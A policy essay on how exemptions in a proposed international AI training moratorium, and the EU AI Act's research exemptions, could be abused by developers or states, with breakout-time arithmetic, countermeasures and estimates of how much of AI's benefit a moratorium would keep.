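These cases are famous because something went wrong, so we cannot estimate from them how often exemptions fail. More than 180 countries without nuclear weapons have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only a few have tried to use a peaceful programme to build a bomb. Exemptions for methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol almost disappeared within 20 years. A fair estimate would have to include uneventful exemptions like these, which researchers study far less.

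Three cases are also too few to separate the causes. India and the Soviet Union faced no inspections, used vague definitions and had strong military reasons to go ahead, and any one of these might have been enough. India's test is also weak evidence about Articles IV and V, since neither applied to it.

We also don't know what would have happened without the exemptions. Norway kept its objection to the whaling moratorium and has hunted commercially for most of the time since, without needing a research permit. If Article VIII had not existed, Japan might have kept its objection too and killed more whales than it did under its permits.

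## How exemptions for AI could be abused

Each of the treaty cases concerned a single permission. A moratorium on AI training would contain many, and people could misuse them in four ways. A developer can falsely describe a forbidden project as a permitted one. Several lawful projects can add up to a forbidden result, sometimes without anyone lying. An exemption can widen a little each time it is renewed. Finally, equipment that a country owns lawfully can shorten its breakout time. The four examples below are invented because no training moratorium exists.

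### An example of each problem

Suppose a company asks for an exemption to train a "research assistant for chemists" with 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The training data consist of scientific papers, textbooks and computer code, as the application states. But the company intends to sell the model as a general assistant, and the data are broad enough to produce one. Before training, reviewers can judge the application only from the company's own documents. The lie is still hard to keep up, because the engineers know about it, and so does anyone who has seen the sales plan.

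Capability research labelled as safety research is harder to catch, because it may also be real safety research. The MIRI draft lists safety evaluations among the activities that could receive special permission. A laboratory might run one project to write difficult programming tasks that test whether a model cheats, another to make a model's reasoning easier to follow, and a third to remove misleading text from training data. A reviewer could reasonably approve all three, but together they give the laboratory harder tasks, better reasoning and cleaner data, which is much of what it needs to train a stronger model. To notice this, a reviewer would have to look at the laboratory's work as a whole.

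A security exception can grow in small steps. At sensitive sites, the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, since intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want any monitoring of their data centres. A government might begin with 2,000 chips for analysing satellite images, add cyber defence the next year, and then add the contractors who write its software. If the number of chips doubled every year, the site would have 64,000 after five years. Each request would look like a modest extension of the last, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to object.

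The last problem is that a data centre built for a permitted use could later be used for forbidden training. Most chips that run chatbots can also train models, and a government that built a data centre for its hospitals may be replaced by one that wants a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart think owners could probably repurpose even some specialised inference chips for training without much effort, though others may be unsuitable because they can only perform operations in a fixed order. They estimate that chips designed to be bad at training are one to four years away.

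### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, imposes duties on suppliers of AI and bans certain uses. It has to separate science from product development, as a moratorium would. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Lawyers call these research exemptions, although strictly they are scope exclusions. Nobody grants them, so developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, at least until an authority disagrees.

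Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads the exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly. On this reading, a model built for both science and something else doesn't qualify. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH relaxes some rules for scientific work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. This suggests two tests, the scale of the research and its purpose. Models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception would pass both, as would models trained for interpretability research. Finding ways to use chips more efficiently would count as product development.

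On this reading, the chemists' assistant clearly fails, because the company plans to sell it for other uses. The three safety projects are much less clear. Pistillo concedes that purpose alone gives a hazy boundary, since general findings may later help someone train a stronger model. Scale is an imperfect test too, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A moratorium should still give scale more weight than purpose, because a large enough training run is dangerous whatever it is for.

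Article 2(8) would be a poor model for a moratorium if it covered everything a company does before release. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and a company could use such a model for AI research without ever selling it. Whether the Act covers models that companies use only internally is unsettled. Pistillo thinks that the two articles hardly support excluding internal use altogether, and that using a system inside the company may already count as putting it into service.

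*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies could practise "avoision" under the EU AI Act, keeping to the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. A company could present commercial work as research and keep the findings to itself. It could also ignore the use of its research department's models and data in its products. A developer might avoid the Act's thresholds by spreading training over so many devices that nobody can count the compute, or by picking benchmarks on which its model looks harmless.

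These are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documented avoision under the Act so far, and they support their predictions partly with cases from other fields, including Japan's whaling. Their closest example from AI is that datasets released only for research have sometimes ended up in commercial use, but this is not an abuse of Article 2(6). Still, the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that exemptions under a moratorium would not be abused, because the incentive could be much larger. They cite estimates that complying with the Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems, whereas permission to train a model that is forbidden to everyone else could be worth billions.

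Wernick and Meding (2026) make the opposite complaint in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*. They consider a university team that builds a model for a study and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face, as leading AI conferences encourage. The upload may count as placing the model on the market even though the team charges nothing. The research exemption would then no longer protect the team, which could face duties written for large companies, depending on what it published. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems go up to €15 million.

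This too is legal analysis, and no court has settled the question. Under the Act, making something available on the market requires a "commercial activity", and Wernick and Meding discuss the counterargument that academic publication isn't one. They find it unconvincing because the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, which public bodies can violate as well. They put the probability that the Act will influence research above 50%, by analogy with the EU's data protection law, which caused difficulties for medical research. This estimate is a judgement, and they don't report any researcher who has withheld a model because of the Act.

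If both analyses are right, the wording makes the exemption too easy for a company with good lawyers to exploit and also restricts universities too much. Keeping a model secret helps preserve the exemption, while publishing the model may end it. A moratorium could avoid some of these problems by treating findings and weights separately. Exempt researchers could be free to publish their findings, unless those findings make training cheaper, but would have to keep the weights of a dangerous model under control.

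### Breakout arithmetic and inspection intervals

A false description takes months to prepare, but a country that already has the chips can break out much faster. If it has *N* chips, each performing *r* FLOP per second, and a training run uses a share *u* of that speed, then a run of *C* FLOP takes

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*) seconds.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a large training run can realistically use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

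| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead of five for 16 chips because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast. On their assumptions, the large facility would need less than 3 hours for the smaller run and 58 days for the larger one.

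A country that cheated with a 7-hour run of 10^24 FLOP would usually get a weaker model than it could download, because dozens of models had already passed that level by mid-2025. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known runs of 2025, would be more serious. But the country might not have to start from nothing. If it already had the weights of a frontier model, it could do 10^26 FLOP of further training in 29 days. These figures all leave out the time needed to prepare data, replace broken chips and restore fast connections between chips.

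Inspectors have to discover a run and governments have to stop it before it finishes, so the interval between inspections plus the governments' reaction time must be shorter than the breakout time. Monthly inspections would catch the 145-day run when it was at most about a fifth complete, leaving governments nearly four months to react. Inspections every 90 days, which is how often the MIRI draft requires countries to update their chip registers, could leave them less than two months.

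Scheduled inspections cannot stop a training run that takes 7 hours, so the MIRI draft requires continuous monitoring at every site above 16 H100-equivalents. But its procedures for handling suspected violations are much slower. A country has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself. In five days, 100,000 chips can perform 1.7×10^25 FLOP, 17 times the ceiling. After the Executive Council calls a challenge inspection, the country has another 24 hours to open the site, in which the same chips can perform 3.5×10^24 FLOP.

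The largest sites need inspectors stationed on site and chips that shut down when monitoring data stop arriving. An alarm alone should not shut the chips down, since most alarms would be false. A site with 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, so visits every two weeks might be enough if continuous monitoring proved too expensive.

These intervals would not stay adequate for long. At the threefold yearly improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, a result that first took 145 days would take 48 after a year and 16 after two. By then the run could fit between two monthly visits. Over the same two years, the time 16 chips need to match what 10^24 FLOP achieved at the start would fall from five years to less than seven months. Restrictions on research should slow these improvements, but nobody knows by how much. Inspectors would have to review their intervals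 at least once a year, and immediately after any discovery that greatly reduces the compute needed for training.

### Countermeasures and their costs to honest users

Inspectors can enforce **quantity limits** without judging anyone's motives. If each laboratory had one yearly compute allowance for all its exempt work, the three safety projects would at least count against the same total. The MIRI draft would address breakout by letting the Executive Council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. Honest users would face higher prices if demand for AI services grew faster than the supply of chips. Countries that own few chips today could also reasonably object, since a limit that mainly allowed replacement would preserve the existing distribution.

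**Separate facilities** for training and inference would make unauthorised training easier to spot. Concentrating chips in a few places would also make them easier to switch off in an emergency. Some owners would have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider too burdensome because cloud customers already work this way. That holds for most companies, but less so for a hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere or a small country that would have to train its models on a neighbour's territory. Chips reserved for training would also sit idle between approved runs.

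The most direct way to counter false descriptions of a project's purpose is to have outsiders judge that purpose. Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third-party risk assessments, because companies that assess themselves have too much freedom to choose a convenient category. Under a moratorium, the assessors could compare an application with the developer's business plans, and later with what people actually use the model for. This takes time and exposes trade secrets, and it burdens small teams most because they have no legal department. An allowance such as the MIRI draft's 10^22 FLOP, below which no explanation is required, would spare most of them. Wernick and Meding want university researchers who do have to comply with the AI Act to receive the same relief as start-ups and small companies.

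**Whistleblowers** can reveal abuses that don't appear in documents. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, so a large secret project would probably involve people whom other governments could identify and approach. Their draft forbids retaliation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent reporting, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Honest companies would face few burdens beyond occasional malicious reports and leaked secrets. Governments may object more strongly because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a reward could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. Whistleblowers also help little when an exemption widens through lawful, openly approved steps, because there is no violation to report.

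**Expiry dates** address that problem better, provided that reviewers compare each renewal with the original exemption and not just with the previous one. The growth from 2,000 chips to 64,000 would then be obvious. But a company that develops self-driving cars can't plan around a permit that may disappear next year. Small, open and low-risk projects could have permits that last several years, while large or secret ones could be reviewed annually. When a permit expires, its holder still has the chips it bought. Chips typically wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a limit on production would gradually reduce the remaining stock.

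**Graduated penalties** allow inspectors to respond to a small violation without treating it as an attempt to build superintelligence. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council require more monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action to stop the work. A laboratory that miscounted its compute by 10% and reported the mistake should face little more than extra checks, because a severe penalty would lead the next laboratory to hide its mistake. For deliberate violations, a fine has to exceed the value of the forbidden model, or companies will break the rule and pay the fine.

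The draft has no reliable way to penalize the United States or China. The council must find a violation before it can impose any penalty, and each of the two countries could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. The other could still act alone, but that would be a confrontation between two nuclear powers rather than a graduated penalty.

### When an exemption is too narrow

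Drafters could prevent much of this abuse by allowing almost nothing, but states would then have less reason to join. Scher and colleagues treat permitted use as part of what members gain by joining. Members could keep, make and buy AI chips under supervision, while countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. This benefit loses most of its value if members can hardly use their chips.

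Suppose a country with 100,000 chips joins under generous exemptions and hides 5% of its computing power from inspectors. Those 5,000 chips would need about eight years to perform 5×10^26 FLOP. If the same country stayed out because the exemptions were strict, it could use all its chips without inspection and finish in 145 days. Losing access to new chips would eventually hurt the country, but not in the first few months. The comparison leaves out improvements in training methods, which would shorten both times, and it assumes that inspectors would notice if a member switched the rest of its chips to training. Even so, an agreement that such a country joins but partly evades looks much safer than a strict one that it stays out of.

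This is an argument for generous permissions, but not for weak inspection. Scher and colleagues hope that lighter checks at military and intelligence sites will make the agreement more acceptable to some governments, but they warn that others may see different treatment as unfair. A country that suspects its rival of hiding a training run in a secret data centre also has a strong reason to build one of its own. If a government asks for a larger allowance for medical models, negotiators can agree and still have inspectors watch every run. Exempting a large data centre from all inspection is much more dangerous, even if the government promises to use it only for defence.

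## How much of AI's benefit the permitted activities would preserve

Negotiators need some idea of how much benefit a moratorium would lose before they can decide how generous its exemptions should be. Supporters often expect the loss to be small, because people could keep using today's models and developers could keep improving narrow ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) makes a broad version of this claim, that "the vast majority of what people want from AI", including better health and scientific breakthroughs, doesn't require runaway general capabilities.

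Aguirre, who heads the institute, writes in Keep The Future Human that without AGI and superintelligence "we may lose surprisingly little". His main reasons are that people have barely begun to use current systems and that many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech, are already narrow.

Both statements are about giving up AGI or superintelligence. The MIRI draft forbids all new training above 10^24 FLOP, even for a slightly better chatbot. The claim could therefore hold for a narrower ban but not for MIRI's. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting one such narrower ban, a bill against "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Scher and colleagues list forgone capabilities among the drawbacks of their agreement and argue that racing towards superintelligence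 would be worse. They don't claim that the agreement would preserve most of AI's benefits.

### Amodei's case for a large loss

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the opposite view from Aguirre, that never building AGI would mean giving up "massive benefits". The most detailed argument for this view comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He predicts that powerful AI, which he compares to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons as follows:

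1. Roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology.
2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck.
3. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
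4. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could work on them in parallel.
5. Enough talented AI researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells take days to grow and human trials take years. But he expects AI to do nearly everything biologists do, including choosing and directing experiments, and says he doesn't mean a tool for analysing data. He cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle, though one achieved "with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". If he is right, exemptions for narrow AI would preserve only a small part of the medical benefit.

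He is less confident about economic growth, which depends more on human institutions. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects such predictions, quotes him calling 20% annual growth in the developing world "a dream scenario". At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years.

Amodei, who runs a company that sells general models, calls all of this guesswork. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he did not repeat his reasons.

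Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, takes a position between Aguirre and Amodei in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks narrow and less autonomous systems could in principle provide many of the same benefits as more dangerous ones. But he expects the trade-offs to "bite harder" than Aguirre hopes, and he warns supporters of restraint not to play them down.

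### A formula for the retained share

AI's future benefits come from wider use of existing models, better narrow systems, and new general models. A moratorium with exemptions mainly removes the benefits of new general models. How much this matters depends on how large those benefits would have been.

Take some future year and set AI's total benefit in that year, without a moratorium, to 1. Let *n* be the share that would have come from exempt systems, which keep improving under the moratorium. General models would have provided the rest, 1 − *n*. Let *g* be the factor by which the value of each use of a general model would have grown by that year. Under the moratorium this value stays where it is, so general models provide only 1/*g* of what they would have provided. The retained share is

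*R* = *n* + (1 − *n*) / *g*.

If *n* is 0.3 and general models would have become twice as valuable per use, *R* is 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. If they would have become ten times as valuable, *R* is 0.37.

| | *g* = 1.5 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 0.1 | 70% | 55% | 28% | 19% |
| *n* = 0.3 | 77% | 65% | 44% | 37% |
| *n* = 0.6 | 87% | 80% | 68% | 64% |

These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *n* or *g*, but they show what Aguirre and Amodei disagree about. Aguirre's claim holds only if *n* is high or *g* is not far above 1. Amodei's predictions imply a high *g*, at least in biology. If current AI already doubled the pace of biology, which is a generous assumption, it would add one extra year of progress per calendar year. Amodei's tenfold pace would add nine, so *g* would be 9.

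The table overstates the share of benefit a moratorium would retain at high values of *g*, because *n* is a share of the total and the total grows with *g*. Suppose narrow systems would provide 30 units of benefit and general models 70, with *g* at 2. Existing general models would then provide 35 units, and the moratorium would retain 65 of 100. If general models became ten times as valuable as existing ones instead of twice, they would provide 350 units, while narrow systems would still provide 30. The moratorium would still retain 65 units, but that would be only 17% of the new total of 380.

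A low *R* doesn't mean people would be worse off than they are today. If twice as many people used existing models, those models would provide twice as much benefit as now, even if better ones would have provided far more.

The next table uses the formula to compare exemptions. It keeps *n* at 0.3 and assumes that narrow systems would have doubled in value by the chosen year.

| What the moratorium allows | *g* = 2 | *g* = 10 |
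|---|---|---|
| Improving narrow systems, but not running general models | 30% | 30% |
| Running existing systems of both kinds, but not improving either | 50% | 22% |
| Running existing general models and improving narrow systems | 65% | 37% |

At *g* = 2, permission to run existing general models preserves 35 percentage points of the benefit, and permission to improve narrow systems preserves 15. At *g* = 10, permission to run general models preserves only 7 points, and permission to improve narrow systems preserves about twice as much. Someone who expects general models to improve quickly should therefore care more about exemptions for narrow systems.

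The formula assumes that a moratorium wouldn't change how many people use general models or how often. To relax this assumption, let *a* be their use under the moratorium divided by their use without it:

*R* = *n* + (1 − *n*) × *a* / *g*

Use could fall because weaker models suit fewer jobs, or because investors stop paying for new data centres. It could also rise, because it is safer for a company to redesign its work around a model if no better one will replace it in six months. With *n* = 0.3 and *g* = 2, *R* is 55% if *a* is 0.7 and 76% if *a* is 1.3. With *g* = 10, *R* rises only from 35% to 39% over the same range of *a*.

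Existing models can also become more useful through better tools and longer reasoning, so *g* should include only the growth that would have required new training.

### How much room existing models have left

In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

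Large organisations employ 36% of the respondents, so the overall share is about 28%. The share is much lower within any one business function. IDM gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. If the share for IT eventually reached 60%, five times as many IT departments would be using agents, without any new model.

The respondents describe their own organisations, and "scaling" can mean a few teams or the whole company. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, but that gives it little reason to understate adoption, so the low figures for individual functions are probably not underestimates.

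Models far weaker than those a moratorium would leave available have already made workers more productive. In a study published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant, based on an early GPT model, that suggested replies during text chats. Agents who had the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced improved most, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but at slightly lower quality.

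AI can speed up a task without raising a company's profits by as much. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records from 2023 and 2024. They found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time and had almost no effect on pay or hours. The models have improved since then, but profits from AI are still concentrated in few companies. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) cites McKinsey's November 2025 finding that about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their company's operating profit to AI.

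One explanation for these results is that companies haven't had the time or training to use existing models well, or haven't redesigned work around them. If so, those models could still provide a great deal of value, and a moratorium would sacrifice less of AI's benefit. Another is that the models are not reliable enough for most jobs, in which case wider use won't help much and companies need better models. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, but the Danish study gives some support to the first, because workers saved more time where their employers encouraged them to use chatbots.

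### Slow diffusion and fast upgrades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both computer scientists at Princeton University, make a general case for the first reading. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing products, and from the slower process by which people and institutions adopt them. Their example is electricity. Factories gained little from merely replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Productivity rose only after owners rearranged the factory floor and retrained the workers, which took about 40 years.

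They see similar delays in AI. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to take decades in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

A moratorium on training stops only part of this process. If adoption takes decades, organisations would spend the first years of a halt learning to use the models they already have, and *g* would matter little in those years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw this conclusion, and they oppose restricting who can build AI, partly because slow adoption also gives society time to deal with the risks. Slow adoption would therefore reduce both the benefit lost to a moratorium and the need for one.

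Software is the main exception to slow diffusion. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. These companies are unusual because their staff build the models and can check code by running it.

Customers who already use a model also upgrade quickly. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 people who built AI products for companies. In the previous year 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 11% had changed suppliers. A month after Claude Sonnet 4 came out, 45% of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using it.

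Ordinary users were slower to adopt reasoning models. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that only 7% of paying ChatGPT Plus users had used them on a given day before the release of GPT-5, although the models had been available to them for months. The share rose to 24% soon after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason, which suggests that many users had not been avoiding the better models but hadn't selected them.

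Organisations are slow to adopt AI when they first have to rebuild their work around it, but quick to replace one model with another. A software company that already runs thousands of AI agents would therefore lose a good deal in the first year of a moratorium, while a hospital still deciding whether to let AI draft its letters would lose almost nothing at first.

### Scientific results from narrow and general systems

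Narrow systems have the longer record of useful scientific results. AlphaFold earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its weather model GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Developers could keep improving systems like these under a moratorium, though the largest would need individual approval.

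The drug rentosertib shows that narrow AI systems can help design new medicines, but that the rest of drug development still takes years. Insilico Medicine began its search around 2019, using AI to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule against it. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. The trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

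General models have recently done more in mathematics, reaching the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of their results come from inference that a moratorium would allow. In 2025 Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, in which existing Gemini models propose changes to a program and a second program scores them. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The matrix result would probably be lawful under the MIRI draft, as long as nobody used it to make training cheaper, but the research on Gemini's training would not.

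Companies chose to publicise these successes, so we can't use them to estimate *n*, but they do suggest that it differs greatly by field. For weather it may be close to 1. In mathematics it is probably low, because general models have overtaken specialised ones, although existing general models would remain available. The value for drug discovery is disputed. AlphaFold supports Aguirre's view that biologists mainly need better tools, but Amodei expects the largest gains from systems that decide what to investigate, which no narrow system yet does.

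### Ageing models and the price of running them

Existing models lose value as the world changes. A model trained in 2026 won't know a programming language created in 2030 unless it reads the documentation each time. Suppose general models lost 5% of their value per use each year. After ten years they would keep about 60% of that value, and with *n* = 0.3 and *g* = 2 the retained share of AI's benefit would fall from 65% to 51%. Search engines and small training updates would slow the decline, which is a good reason to permit both.

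Falling prices have the opposite effect, because people use models more when they cost less. FM Magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that operating costs limit AI use at several companies. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

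Prices are unlikely to keep falling as fast under a moratorium. Much of the fall came from new, smaller models that matched older, larger ones. Developers could still train small models below the ceiling, but the MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient training and faster chips, and any limit on chip production could even raise prices. Better software for running models would still help, if the research restrictions allow it.

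### Defence against attackers

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. A moratorium would deny defenders stronger models, but if everyone complied, attackers would not have them either. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in software, so if it stayed the best in the world, defenders could use it to gradually find and repair most of them.

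Scher and colleagues describe a period in which AI can already attack critical computer systems but hasn't yet helped secure all of them. Each new model could start another such period, so a moratorium would give defenders time to finish, as long as they have access to the strongest existing models. Attackers could still improve open-weight models with small, illegal training runs, and a government that secretly trained a stronger model would face defences built against weaker ones.

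Defenders have less time to catch up in biology, because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software update. Scher and colleagues say biological weapons may be a case where attack is cheap and defence is infeasibly difficult. If so, stronger AI might increase the danger more than the protection, and a moratorium could bring a net gain that *R* doesn't include.

### Who would bear the losses

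*R* adds up all benefits, whoever receives them. Investors would probably lose first. In spring 2026 the five largest builders of AI data centres were on course to spend more than $650 billion that year, according to The Next Web. That spending makes sense only if large productivity gains follow. Letting companies keep running models would protect part of this investment, since the data centres could still serve customers. It would do much less for companies whose value depends on their next model. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

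Some workers would gain from a moratorium. Aguirre expects AI to replace far fewer jobs entirely if nobody builds AGI, though he still expects many people to lose work over several years. Amodei, who opposes a moratorium, also wants policies that slow job losses and give society time to adjust. The formula counts the money a company saves by replacing its staff with a new model as a benefit, but leaves out the wages those workers lose.

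Poor countries could lose more than investors would, even if the sums are smaller. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Existing models can already provide a cheap medical assistant, which could be worth a great deal where doctors are scarce. Going without a new malaria treatment would be a much greater loss. Amodei is not sure that the benefits of powerful AI would reach poor countries without a deliberate effort.

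### Cures that arrive late

Aguirre accepts that some cures would come later under his plan and calls this "a real cost". He argues that waiting is still better, because almost everyone would get the benefits in the end, whereas a disaster could be permanent. Whether waiting is better depends on how long it lasts. Carlsmith calculates an average risk of death of 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million annual deaths among 8 billion people. At that rate, about 7% of the people alive at the start of a ten-year halt would die before it ended, and about 14% during a twenty-year halt. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

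Slow drug approval would delay much of this harm. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that a new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to pass through American or European regulation, and that without reform AI would overload the system. Suppose a moratorium runs from 2027 to 2032. A drug that a new general model would have designed in 2027 would have reached patients in about 2034, so few people would die during the moratorium for lack of such drugs. After 2034, patients would get treatments about five years later than they could have. The time between design and use would be shorter for very effective treatments. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID within nine months, and Amodei expects AI to produce more treatments that work that well.

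Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who weighs these deaths against the danger of superintelligence. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. On these assumptions, a year's delay is worth it only if it reduces the risk of dying from superintelligence by more than the ordinary risk of dying during that year. Even if the danger starts at 99%, the case for delay depends on how fast it falls. Bostrom concludes that a halt of a few years at most could be justified, but not one of a decade or more.

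Carlsmith accepts the structure of this argument but thinks Bostrom leaves out too much by ignoring future generations. He estimates that even if safe superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

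Exemptions can reduce how much safety progress a year's delay must produce to be worthwhile. Suppose safe advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, or 30 million a year. By Bostrom's reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.38 percentage points. If exempt medical systems prevented 6 million of those deaths during the halt, the required reduction would fall to 0.3 points. It would rise again if the world became more dangerous during the halt, for instance because existing models helped someone make a pathogen.
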